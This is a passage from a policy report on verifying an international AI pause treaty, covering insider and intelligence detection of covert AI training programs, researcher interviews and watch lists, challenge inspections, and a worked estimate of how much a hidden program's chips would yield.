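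Support staff can outnumber researchers. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the threat is a secret network of tens of thousands of small groups of chips, which technicians would have to visit for setup and repairs. If each technician looked after 50 groups, a network of 20,000 would need 400 technicians, more than most of the research teams described earlier. Not all of these technicians would recognize a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the problem that insiders may lack the information to do so. An engineer at an undeclared site might assume that the government had declared it.

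Insiders also influence one another. They share managers, pay and political loyalties, and a colleague's arrest may frighten all of them into silence. A scandal or a dangerous experiment could instead give many of them a reason to talk at once. If a verifier thinks a team of 1,000 is equally likely to be very loyal, with a *p* of 4 in a million, or resentful, with a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the five-year chance of exposure is 51%. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula greatly overstates this chance, at 92%. After several years without a disclosure, the team is more likely to be loyal than resentful, so the verifier should lower its estimate of the chance of exposure in later years.

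The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving it, as *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains. Payments to informants increase the gain, and asylum that covers an informant's family reduces the loss. If such offers tripled *p* from 1 in 10,000, the five-year chance of exposure for 1,000 people would rise from 39% to 78%. If surveillance and threats against relatives cut *p* to a tenth, the chance would fall to 5%. A government can also intercept an informant's messages, so that an attempt to reveal the program exposes only the informant.

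Scher and colleagues note that people working on a secret AI project may themselves fear superintelligence. That unusual motive to expose the project could push *p* above what the past cases suggest, although a program would presumably try to recruit people who don't share the fear, or who fear a foreign rival more.

### Discovery by foreign intelligence

Grimes's model leaves out discovery from outside, through satellites, intercepted messages, payments or stolen files. If this happens at a yearly rate *d*, the formula becomes:

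*chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−(N × p + d) × t)*

If each of 150 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the program in a given year, insiders contribute 0.015 expected disclosures a year. If the rate of outside discovery, *d*, were 0.05 a year, an arbitrary figure for illustration, the five-year chance of exposure would be 28%, compared with 7% from insiders alone. For a small team, outside discovery could easily be the larger danger, because much of it depends on chips and buildings rather than staff. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces of every kind, however, so this danger would also fall as a program shrinks.

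Iran shows how uneven discovery can be. CSIS, a Washington think tank, infers from the precision of the American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 that the two countries' intelligence services had deeply penetrated Iran's nuclear program. Yet Israel had earlier failed to connect one of the Amad sites to the weapons project. The two routes overlap when a foreign service recruits an insider, who should be counted only under *p* to avoid counting the same risk twice. A service that finds a secret site may keep quiet to protect its source, so one government can know about a violation long before the treaty's inspectors do.

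### Experts who disappear from view

Possible signs of a covert AI project include well-known researchers who stop publishing, leave a company without naming a new employer, or move to an obscure institute. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that people with the key skills aren't working on covert projects. Scher notes that nuclear inspectors already collect and analyze scientific papers, but expects this to work mainly against rule-breakers who aren't trying to hide their work.

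A halt in publication has exposed a secret program before. In 1940 a committee of American scientists persuaded most of their colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from foreign journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. However, it is much easier to interpret why a whole field stops publishing than why one person does.

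Most individual disappearances would be innocent. People fall ill, found companies or join employers that don't publish. Most of DeepSeek's authors are missing from at least one of its main papers. Suppose that 10% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies drop out of view each year for ordinary reasons, and that a covert program takes another 50. Only 50 of the 550 missing people, or 9%, would belong to the program. If verifiers initially put the chance that such a program existed at 10%, the chance that any one missing person belonged to it would be about 1%.

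A treaty that banned research would make the sign weaker still, because thousands of people would stop publishing and change jobs to obey it. Verifiers would learn more from the movements of groups. If a network engineer, a data specialist and an expert in reinforcement learning left different companies within weeks and moved to the same town, verifiers would have a better reason to look for a data center nearby.

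### Why a small team is not always safer

In the insider model, the chance of exposure depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years they work. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project each year, a team of 300 working for two years has a 6% chance of exposure, and so does a team of 75 working for eight. Cutting staff therefore doesn't reduce this risk if the work takes proportionally longer, and it gives foreign intelligence more time to discover the project.

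Cutting staff usually slows research less than proportionally, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. If speed grows with the square root of headcount, 75 people need four years to do what 300 do in two. The smaller team's insider risk falls to 3%, but its longer project leaves more time for exposure by other means. If *d*, the yearly chance of such exposure, is 0.05, the total chance of exposure is 21% for the smaller team and 15% for the larger one. If *d* is 0.01, the totals are 7% and 8%.

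Below a certain size, the team can't do the job. The earlier estimate was that following the frontier takes 50 to 200 skilled people. Secrecy would raise that number, and AI assistants would lower it.

The risk of exposure depends as much on a program's length as on its size. If each member had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the program, a team of 200 that spent two years reproducing a model at Kimi K3's level would have a 4% chance of exposure by an insider. At Grimes's highest rate, the chance would be 9%. For 500 people who spent ten years trying to reach superintelligence, the chances would be 39% and 71%. Verifiers can therefore expect insiders to be much more likely to expose a long attempt to pass the frontier than a quick copy of an existing model.

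## Monitoring researchers to verify a treaty

Inspectors who can't find a hidden data center might still find the people who work there, or hear from one of them. Article IX of the MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would have every member state appoint an agency for this task. The agency would stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to forbidden topics, explain the rules, punish violations and run a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident.

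A rival would not trust these national agencies, so American and Chinese officials would also do some of the checking themselves. They would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and track where they are employed. They would also place auditors in organizations whose permitted work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research, including former AI labs. Their findings would go to the treaty's Executive Council, whose founding members would be the United States and China.

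As an example of how to track researchers' jobs, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. People paid by such a program routinely report where they work, so verifiers need less surveillance to track them. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the Horinger data center.

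### Informants, auditors and signed statements

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for checking declared organizations, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Nearly all of the eight mechanisms for finding covert projects involve getting information from people. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among them and sting operations last.

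The model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its largest cases, in which three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the informants received $83 million.

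A state that breaks an AI treaty may never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would need a separate fund to reward informants. The MIRI draft includes no such payments, because governments might see them as bribing citizens to betray their country. It offers informants and their families asylum, travel documents and protection from retaliation, and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law set aside 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives informants no protection from their own governments.

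The SEC's record is only partly relevant, because its informants report a company to a government that protects them. In a covert program, the government itself is breaking the rules. Scher and Thiergart therefore want reporting channels that would still work under intense state surveillance.

Intelligence services would look for the people who don't come forward. Scher suggests that they check financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, intercept communications and talk to people close to researchers. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technology and have banned interference with that monitoring. Baker and colleagues at RAND note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A country with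 a weak service could rely partly on the United States and China, which would have strong reasons to watch each other.

Resident auditors and signed statements apply to declared organizations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at AI labs would do a similar job and might also notice if several specialists left at once. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. American executives already certify their companies' accounts this way and face criminal penalties for lying. Scher calls the method cheap but expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

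Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues about whether to develop better lie detectors. The CIA and NSA test all their staff with polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work reliably for screening. Scher would fund better technology, since even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing it, because governments could abuse a lie detector that worked.

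### Interviews under the chemical weapons treaty and in Iraq

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors interview any employee of a site they inspect, but only with government representatives in the room. The government can object that a question is irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, inspectors submit it to the government in writing. They may record any refusal in their report. These rules suit factual questions about equipment and records, but an employee who wants to accuse the government would be unlikely to do so in front of its officials.

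UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger rights. In November 2002, the Security Council allowed them to interview people inside or outside the country with no Iraqi officials present (USINFO, 2002). Hans Blix headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, Blix considered interviews an important source because a big weapons program would involve many people, and earlier inspectors had learned a great deal from interviews.

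Private interviews were slow to start.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 16 | 0 |
| March 7 | 38 | 10 |
| March 18, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The January figures come from a joint press statement (IAEA, 2003), which describes two people in a row who refused to talk without a witness. By March, Iraq seemed to be encouraging people to be interviewed alone, and seven of the ten acceptances came in a single week. But Blix told the Security Council, in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab, that it was still hard to rule out outside influence on anyone interviewed inside Iraq.

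Inspectors also depended on Iraq to tell them whom to interview. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which gives the final count of 14, reports that Iraq supplied 31 lists of scientists. Only five of the lists named people who had handled and destroyed banned weapons materials. Iraq's anthrax was one of the main open questions, and some of these people had helped destroy it, but the inspectors had to leave before interviewing them.

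The IAEA, which handled nuclear questions, did better. Iraq gave it a list of 430 key technical staff and their current workplaces, which covered most of the essential people, according to the Iraq Inquiry. The agency interviewed 17 of them at places it chose. At first they would speak only with an Iraqi observer present. Later they came alone but asked for the interviews to be recorded, and only two eventually agreed to talk in private without a recording. Most of the interviews were still a significant help, so even people who are afraid to speak freely can clear up technical facts.

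After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear program. Many Iraqi scientists had evidently told the truth when they denied everything, but nobody was reassured because the government might have dictated their answers. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by the UN inspection agency UNMOVIC, concluded that making a country prove it has nothing to hide leads to endless inspections. Inspections went smoothly in South Africa and Libya, which had admitted to past programs and invited inspectors in.

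An AI treaty would have the same difficulty, because most of its members would presumably be innocent and want others to believe it. Interviews would be more convincing if they began when the treaty did and became routine before anyone had made an accusation. They may also deter cheating. Several senior Iraqis said that inspections had discouraged Iraq from restarting banned work, including Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's military industries and defected in 1995. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations about nuclear inspections in the 1990s, one participant calls access to individuals a primary lesson of Iraq.

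### Searching a site at short notice

Tips from informants and interviews are much more useful if inspectors can quickly visit the sites they mention. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty's staff must be ready to carry one out, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022). No member has ever requested one, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years. The right to demand an inspection may deter very little if governments are reluctant to use it.

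The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a site within 24 hours and let officials check people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. It would allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But every inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two states best able to run a covert program, could each block a search of its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it.

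Scher's proposal for international search warrants would avoid some of this difficulty. A judge appointed with the host country's consent would approve each search, so the country would consent once, before anyone suspected it of a violation. A government could still refuse entry, but other governments would learn a good deal from the refusal, as they did in 1993, when North Korea rejected the IAEA's demand for a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

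### How staff back up checks on hardware

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers need years of development before anyone could rely on them against a determined state, but Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready in less than a year.

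The people-based layers of verification also protect the technical ones. Anyone who wanted to defeat a hardware check would need specialists, and each specialist could report the attempt. One expert told Baker's team that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Verifiers could plausibly give most of the leading researchers a safe way to report.

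Technical records in turn make interviews more useful. In one of the team's proposals, employees privately read what their employer has declared about their own work and tell the verifier whether it is accurate. Their answers are easier to check than a general denial. The employees would make short, regular visits to a building the verifier controls, all the same length so that an informant didn't stand out. This would avoid much of the problem in Iraq, where an invitation to a private interview drew attention to the person invited.

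Technical layers of verification help little with hidden compute, because verifiers can attach sensors only to chips they know about. People who could report it matter more, and many of them are not researchers. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and finance and procurement employees among those who would know about an undeclared data center. They propose paying rewards only for reports that someone else can confirm, to discourage false accusations. They also say nobody knows how well any of this would work against a state whose staff are loyal.

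### A watch list of 20,000 people

Suppose verifiers keep a list of 20,000 people with relevant skills, which fits Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands, and that 100 of them work in a covert program. A first signal, such as an unexplained job change, flags 80% of the program's members and 5% of everyone else. Verifiers then interview the people flagged, and the interviews raise suspicion about 60% of the members and 5% of the others. These rates are invented for illustration.

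| Step | Program members | Other people | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Picked out by the signal | 80 | 995 | 7% |
| Still suspect after an interview | 48 | 50 | 49% |

Of every 14 people the signal alone flags, 13 are not members, even though its error rates seem low. After the interviews, about half the remaining suspects are members, which is enough to justify a closer investigation but not an accusation. This result depends heavily on honest answers. If the state's control over its people cut the interviews' detection rate from 60% to 10%, only eight of the 58 remaining suspects would be members.

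The number of suspects can also help verifiers judge whether a program exists. The signal would flag about 1,000 people without a program and 1,075 with one. That difference is too small to rely on, because a false-alarm rate of 5.4% instead of 5% would also produce it. After the interviews, the totals are 50 without a program and 98 with one, so verifiers would have to misjudge the false-alarm rate by a factor of two to confuse the two cases. But errors in the two steps may be linked. For example, a nervous person who has just changed jobs for private reasons could be wrongly flagged at both.

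Interviewing everyone on the list would avoid singling anyone out. A team holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year would see 400 people, so 50 teams could cover the whole list each year.

A ban would change these numbers. Scher informally estimates that it would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people would obey it for the usual reasons, such as fear of punishment and social stigma, and because investors would pull out of illegal work. If few law-abiding people still ran suspicious-looking experiments, a signal based on such experiments might have a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%. It would then flag 199 innocent people and the 80 members, raising the members' share of those flagged from 7% to 29%. Signals based on job changes would get worse at first, though.

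### Objections to watching researchers

In the example, the first step would also put nearly a thousand innocent people under suspicion, and a government could use the same list to harass its critics. Scher acknowledges that governments could use the mechanisms to repress political opponents and suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower channels among the least dangerous. Among the most dangerous are monitoring software on work computers and secured offices where researchers may not bring personal devices.

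Verifiers could limit the harm by agreeing on a narrow set of questions and using software that reports only possible violations. These safeguards restrain foreign inspectors more than a researcher's own government. Article IX requires each state to track its researchers and punish offenders, and a repressive state could use the treaty as an excuse to do more. In China, which already controls where leading AI staff may travel, the treaty might add little to the state's power. Such monitoring would be a bigger change in a democracy, and courts might strike it down. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech. In 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

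Interviewees can face pressure from foreign inspectors as well as from their own state. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that before the Iraq war, some American officials wanted inspectors to take weapons experts out of the country by force. Blix answered, "We are not going to abduct anybody." The MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but an informant would least like to talk in front of an observer from the home state. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral settings and guarantees of safety. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, both sides would agree on the questions beforehand, and employees could tell their employer afterward if the verifier had gone beyond them. That would protect interviewees from foreign pressure without an observer in the room.

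A state that controls its scientists also controls much of what verifiers hear about them. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers check whether a state has sent the right people to interviews by comparing its list with publications and social media, and by testing whether each person knows what the job requires. A treaty could also count a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. But Iraq's limited cooperation came under sanctions and the threat of invasion, and UNMOVIC's staff considered such pressure crucial. Nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States or China, so interviews there would depend much more on both governments wanting the treaty to last.

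Another objection is that the relevant skills are common in permitted work. The MIRI draft would still allow AI research for medicine or drug discovery, and companies would still run existing models in large data centers. An engineer who keeps a permitted cluster working has many of the skills a secret one needs. Verifiers would therefore learn little from a person's skills and would have to look at the work itself. Scher suggests that researchers in sensitive areas register their plans in advance. An unregistered project would then be a violation that is hard to pass off as a misunderstanding.

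A list built from past jobs and papers would also miss recent graduates and become less complete every year. Verifiers could add everyone who finishes a relevant degree, but at the same error rates a list of 100,000 people would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and only 1.6% of the people flagged would belong to the program. A more practical approach would be to concentrate on the experienced people who could teach a young team and rely on informants for the rest, since a recent graduate can report a violation without having been on a list.

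### When AI systems do most of the research

Automation would weaken the watch list most. If AI assistants reduced the number of listed people in the program to ten, the signal would flag eight of them and about 1,000 others. After interviews, 55 suspects would remain, five of them members of the program. Verifiers would do nearly as much work as before and intrude on just as many innocent people, but find far fewer violators.

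Whistleblower channels would keep more of their value, because people would still have to lead the program and maintain its data center. Rewards and offers of asylum should therefore be open to electricians, suppliers and officials from the start, and verifiers should advertise them well beyond the research community. Even if these people know nothing about AI, they can tell verifiers where a building is, and a challenge inspection could then check it.

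Baker's team also suggests requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. Anyone who wanted to remove this behavior would need people to do it, and those people could report the violation. The rule would cover only models made after it took effect, and no one has shown that such training is reliable enough for a treaty to depend on.

The date of the agreement also matters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. If a treaty began soon, verifiers could rely on researchers and other staff for evidence during those years, because a covert program would still need many of them. If it began after AI had taken over most research, verifiers would need the hardware checks from the start.

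## How much the limits take away together: a worked estimate

The formula for useful training can combine a covert program's separate losses into one number. Take a fixed stock of hidden chips, and set at 1 what an experienced lab working openly would get out of it. The covert program's yield from the same chips is then:

*relative yield = utilization × share of work kept after failures × methods*

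Suppose the program reaches half the open lab's utilization, loses 30% of its work to failures and uses methods a year out of date, while efficiency triples every year:

*0.5 × 0.7 × ⅓ = 0.12*

The program would get as much from its chips as the open lab would get from an eighth or a ninth as many, so 10,000 hidden H100s would do the work of about 1,200 in the open lab. The inputs to this estimate are illustrative, but the evidence supports better ones.

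### Better values for each factor

Apertus, the Swiss model mentioned earlier, is the best guide to a newcomer's utilization. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after tuning, each of up to 4,096 chips processed about 723 tokens a second. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 31% of the chips' peak speed, or three-quarters of what Meta reached with Llama 3. ByteDance's improvements over free software imply the same ratio, so 0.75 is a reasonable value for a competent newcomer on familiar chips. For a state that moved a leading lab's staff and code to the hidden site, the value would be close to 1.

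The factor could be lower if the hidden chips were of different types. xAI's first large cluster combined three generations of Nvidia chips, which made it inefficient for training, according to an analysis described in the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

A recent run supports the figure of 0.7 for work kept after failures. Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days, and the run was interrupted 103 times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Excluding time when the company used the cluster for other work, the run achieved about 72% of what uninterrupted training at full speed would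 have. A leading lab's team would achieve about 95%.

The methods factor depends on the treaty. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that if declared labs published almost everything, about two-thirds of their progress in methods would leak. A state with a leading lab would start level with the frontier, and after a year its methods would be about 70% as efficient as the best. A state without a lab would start with published methods, perhaps eight months behind, and after a year its methods would be about a third as efficient as the best.

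The two-thirds figure excludes progress from larger training runs. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, assumes that such runs will account for half of all progress and that a covert program could get that half only by stealing model weights. The post therefore estimates that 38% of total progress would leak. The chip shortage already accounts for the rest of that half, so the methods factor shouldn't count it again.

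### Three cases

The table gives each program's yield a year after the agreement begins. The last row adds the shortage of chips for a program with 1% of the world's computing power. That shortage alone puts the program a hundredfold behind the rest of the world, before any other loss.

| | State with leading labs | State with chips but no such lab | State with leading labs, AI doing most research |
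|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Work kept after failures | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Chips not running AI assistants | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Methods | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.7 to 1 |
| **Relative yield** | **0.67** | **0.17** | **0.53 to 0.76** |
| Total shortage with 1% of world computing power | 150-fold | 570-fold | 130- to 190-fold |

A state with leading labs loses only about a third of its chips' value, mostly because some new methods don't reach it. On Ascend chips, the further losses estimated earlier would lower its yield to between 0.35 and 0.44. The state without a lab gets about a sixth of what an open lab would, somewhat more than in the illustrative case. Both losses are small beside the hundredfold shortage of chips. The Plan A co-author cites a colleague's median estimate that a covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of world computing power, which would double every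 shortage in the last row. Even so, the co-author sees a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force its members to act.

The losses look smaller still when converted into time. Suppose methods at declared labs keep improving threefold a year and two-thirds of this leaks, so the program's methods improve 2.1-fold a year. With 1% of the world's computing power, the state with leading labs would need about six years to match what all the world's chips could have done on the day the agreement began. The state without a lab would need about eight years, plus six to 18 months to get started. Secrecy would also slow both teams' research, especially that of a newly recruited team.

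AI assistants make little difference to the yield because they take up chips and don't speed up a training run. They help with research, where they could find some of the methods that don't leak. If they found all of them, the methods factor would be 1. But declared labs would use similar assistants on far more chips, unless the treaty forbade it.

Suppose the treaty did forbid it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of research, the same square-root rule that Parrack's figures imply. A program with a hundredth of the world's compute would then do research a tenth as fast, and methods whose efficiency would otherwise have tripled in a year would improve by 12%. If AI assistants doubled or nearly tripled the program's research effort, its methods would improve by 25–36% a year. Declared labs under a strict ban might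 improve theirs by about 12% a year. After ten years, the covert program's methods would be three to seven times as efficient as the legal ones. That lead would be substantial, but much smaller than the shortage of chips.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the yield of 0.17 for the state without a leading lab and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high value | Resulting yield | Spread |
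|---|---|---|---|
| Work kept after failures | 0.6 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.5-fold |
| Utilization | 0.5 to 1 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 2-fold |
| Yearly improvement in methods, with a one-year lag | 10× to 1.57× | 0.05 to 0.33 | 6-fold |
| Lag in methods, at 3× a year | 24 to 3 months | 0.06 to 0.40 | 7-fold |

Methods matter much more than skill at running a cluster. The number of chips is more uncertain than any of these inputs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, a 14-fold range.

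The rate of improvement could also be well outside the table's range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months. At that rate, a one-year lag would reduce the yield to below 0.01.

A high rate of progress leaves the program further behind the latest models, but it also helps the program reach a level of capability that is dangerous in itself, because the program copies part of the improvement. At a tenfold yearly rate with the same leak, the state with leading labs would make up its hundredfold shortage in about three years instead of six. An assessor therefore has to say whether an estimate measures the program against the latest models or against a fixed level of capability.

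### Where multiplying misleads

The formula assumes that the program finishes a training run. At one point a fault in an Nvidia software library made large Apertus jobs almost certain to crash at startup, which reduced their yield to zero until the engineers replaced the library. Coles and colleagues traced another fault, in the network software, with help from industry partners, and the paper's co-authors include staff from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE. A covert team would probably not have that help. Rehearsals wouldn't reveal every problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-chip cluster where a storage bottleneck appeared only under the full load of real training.

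A missing specialist or an unusable dataset can stop a program outright. If the state without a lab has a 30% chance of never completing a run, its average yield is 0.17 × 0.7, or about 0.12, but its actual yield would be either zero or about 0.17. An assessor should therefore report the chance of complete failure separately.

The formula also treats losses as fixed, although teams learn to reduce them. Reflection's engineers relaunched the last fifth of their run with the fixes they had accumulated, and the share of time that went to progress they kept rose from 73% to 92%. If the state without a lab did as well and also raised its relative utilization to 0.9, its yield would increase from 0.17 to 0.28. But some losses come back when a team changes its methods. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers had several code failures when they first introduced training on long texts.

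Gains from better methods don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested a group of improvements to the Transformer that, judging by their separate effects, should together have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that they actually cut it by a factor of only 1.3.

Methods and chips aren't independent either, because many methods help more in larger training runs. Forethought cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A covert program's runs would be far larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it's uncertain how large the effect on the program would be.

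Some apparent losses are the same loss counted twice. For example, Chinese labs lag by six to nine months, but their shortage of chips may explain the whole lag. It would therefore be wrong to count it as a lag in methods and then multiply by a factor for the shortage.

Shared causes also widen the range of possible results. A few excellent recruits could raise utilization, reduce failures and improve methods at once. If each of the three factors might be half or double its estimated value, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 3.3 with independent errors, but by a factor of eight if the errors all went in the same direction.

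### What an assessor should ask for

The most useful information is still the number and types of hidden chips, and evidence that the stock isn't growing. In Gan's illustrative model, both sides' computing power keeps growing during a pause. A follower that starts cheating at the outset needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, so one that starts two years later, with more computing power, needs only 5.7 months. A state that secretly makes its own chips would be closer to Gan's model than to this estimate, which assumes a fixed stock.

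An assessor should then find out which methods the program can get. The assessor could use code, training recipes or job records from a suspected site to judge how old its methods are. Declared labs could help measure how fast methods improve by training models with this year's recipe and last year's on the same budget, at the scale of a plausible hidden cluster. The Epoch AI essay likewise calls for larger versions of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, with tests of data and post-training as well as algorithms. The assessor should also ask what the program could do without outside research. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and its own research moves at only 13% of the leader's pace. A program that relied this much on copying would slow down sharply once it had caught up with labs that had stopped.

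For a state without a leading lab, the most important question is whether anyone on the team has completed a training run on thousands of chips. The answer would narrow the estimate of the chance of complete failure, which the other inputs are little help in estimating. The assessor should also ask whether engineers from the chip maker are helping, and how many chips are running AI assistants instead of training or experiments.

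Training logs would settle the remaining factors, but only if it is clear what each figure covers. Reflection reports 21% utilization in steady running and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Both are percentages of the peak speed of newer Nvidia chips, so they can't be compared directly with Llama 3's 41% on H100s.

The estimate also depends on which open lab is used as the standard for experienced chip use. xAI was using only about 11% of the capacity of its roughly 500,000 chips, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. With that figure as the standard, beginners would appear to use their chips better than experts do. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%.
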